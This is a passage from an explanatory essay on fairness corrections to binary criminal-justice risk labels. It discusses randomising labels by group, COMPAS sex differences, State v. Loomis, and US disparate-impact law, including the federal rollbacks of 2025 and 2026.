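A better remedy for a court is to randomise only in defendants' favour. The agency adds the constraint $\theta_{0,0}=\theta_{1,0}=0$, so that nobody with a low-risk label can lose it. This constraint can be met with a limit of 0.10 on both error-rate gaps, but not with exact equality unless the agency labels everyone low risk. Defendants who keep a high-risk label could still complain that others were luckier, but no draw would have made them worse off.

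### Labels that depend on group

The correction also treats people differently because of their group. Only people in group 1 can lose a low-risk label, and someone who does could reasonably object to being made worse off to fix a statistical problem they did not create.

Supporters can answer that ignoring group membership is sometimes unfair too. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that fewer than half of the women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A court that ignores sex will therefore detain some women who are less risky than men it releases. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it made the assessments more accurate.

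That precedent offers only limited support for post-processing. Wisconsin uses sex to bring each person's score closer to their actual risk, whereas the correction in the example uses group membership to change labels at random, which makes them less accurate on average. An agency can defend Wisconsin's practice as a better judgement about the individual, but it has to defend the correction by appealing to fairness between groups.

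An agency that can replace the score can avoid using group membership in individual cases. A developer can use group membership during training or testing to find a fair model, then leave it out of the model's inputs. The search for the fairest of several equally accurate models, described in the previous section, can work this way. An agency that has only a binary label can't do this, because a rule that ignores group membership must apply the same two probabilities to everyone, one for each value of the label. Such a rule multiplies the gaps in false positive and false negative rates by the same factor, and can close them completely only by making the label useless.

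### American law in 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule burdens one group more without good reason. Changing labels at different rates by race is disparate treatment, even if the aim is to reduce disparate impact.

The Constitution's equal protection clause binds courts and county agencies. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that unequal effects alone do not violate it, since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) requires a discriminatory purpose. But courts closely scrutinize any explicit use of race, and the government must show that the use is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2018 some race-conscious college admissions could still pass this test, but Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues note that in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) the Supreme Court barred colleges from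 explicitly considering race. A county would probably struggle to defend a table of probabilities for each race, especially if a model that does not use race could also narrow the gap.

Disparate-impact law comes mainly from statutes and regulations. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many black workers and had little to do with the job. The employer's motive did not matter. Lawmakers have occasionally tried to go further for risk scores. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial instruments to have equal error rates across groups, but it did not pass.

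Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, sharply changed federal policy on disparate impact. According to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*, the order directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law programme, adds that agencies must give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order also directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws.

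The most relevant change for courts and child-welfare agencies is to the regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025, with immediate effect and, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate impact liability* (2025), without the usual public notice and comment. Other departments followed in 2026. HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) reports a Transportation Department rule of June 10, ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar Education Department change in July, and LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations* covers the health department,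 whose remit includes child welfare.

Employment and consumer regulators have also pulled back from disparate impact enforcement. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey & Whitney. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned such cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by the autumn, the EEOC was close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines for employers.

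In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued an opinion that liability based on disparate impact alone is unconstitutional. According to HR Law Watch, the department reasoned that employers who fear such claims may feel pressure to consider race in their decisions. In the department's view, disparate impact can at most serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. Critics dispute the administration's position. HR Dive quotes a former EEOC administrative judge who said that the executive order itself violated federal law.

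An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the department's opinion does not bind the courts. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws. Title VI offers less protection, because the Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private citizens cannot sue to enforce its disparate-impact regulations. With those regulations gone, someone who objects to the racial effects of a county's risk score has little recourse under Title VI without showing intent to discriminate.

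An agency that changes labels by race therefore takes on a legal risk, and federal regulators no longer press it to reduce disparate impact. It still has a reason to measure its error rates because, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes, the government may still infer intentional discrimination from data that show different outcomes by race.
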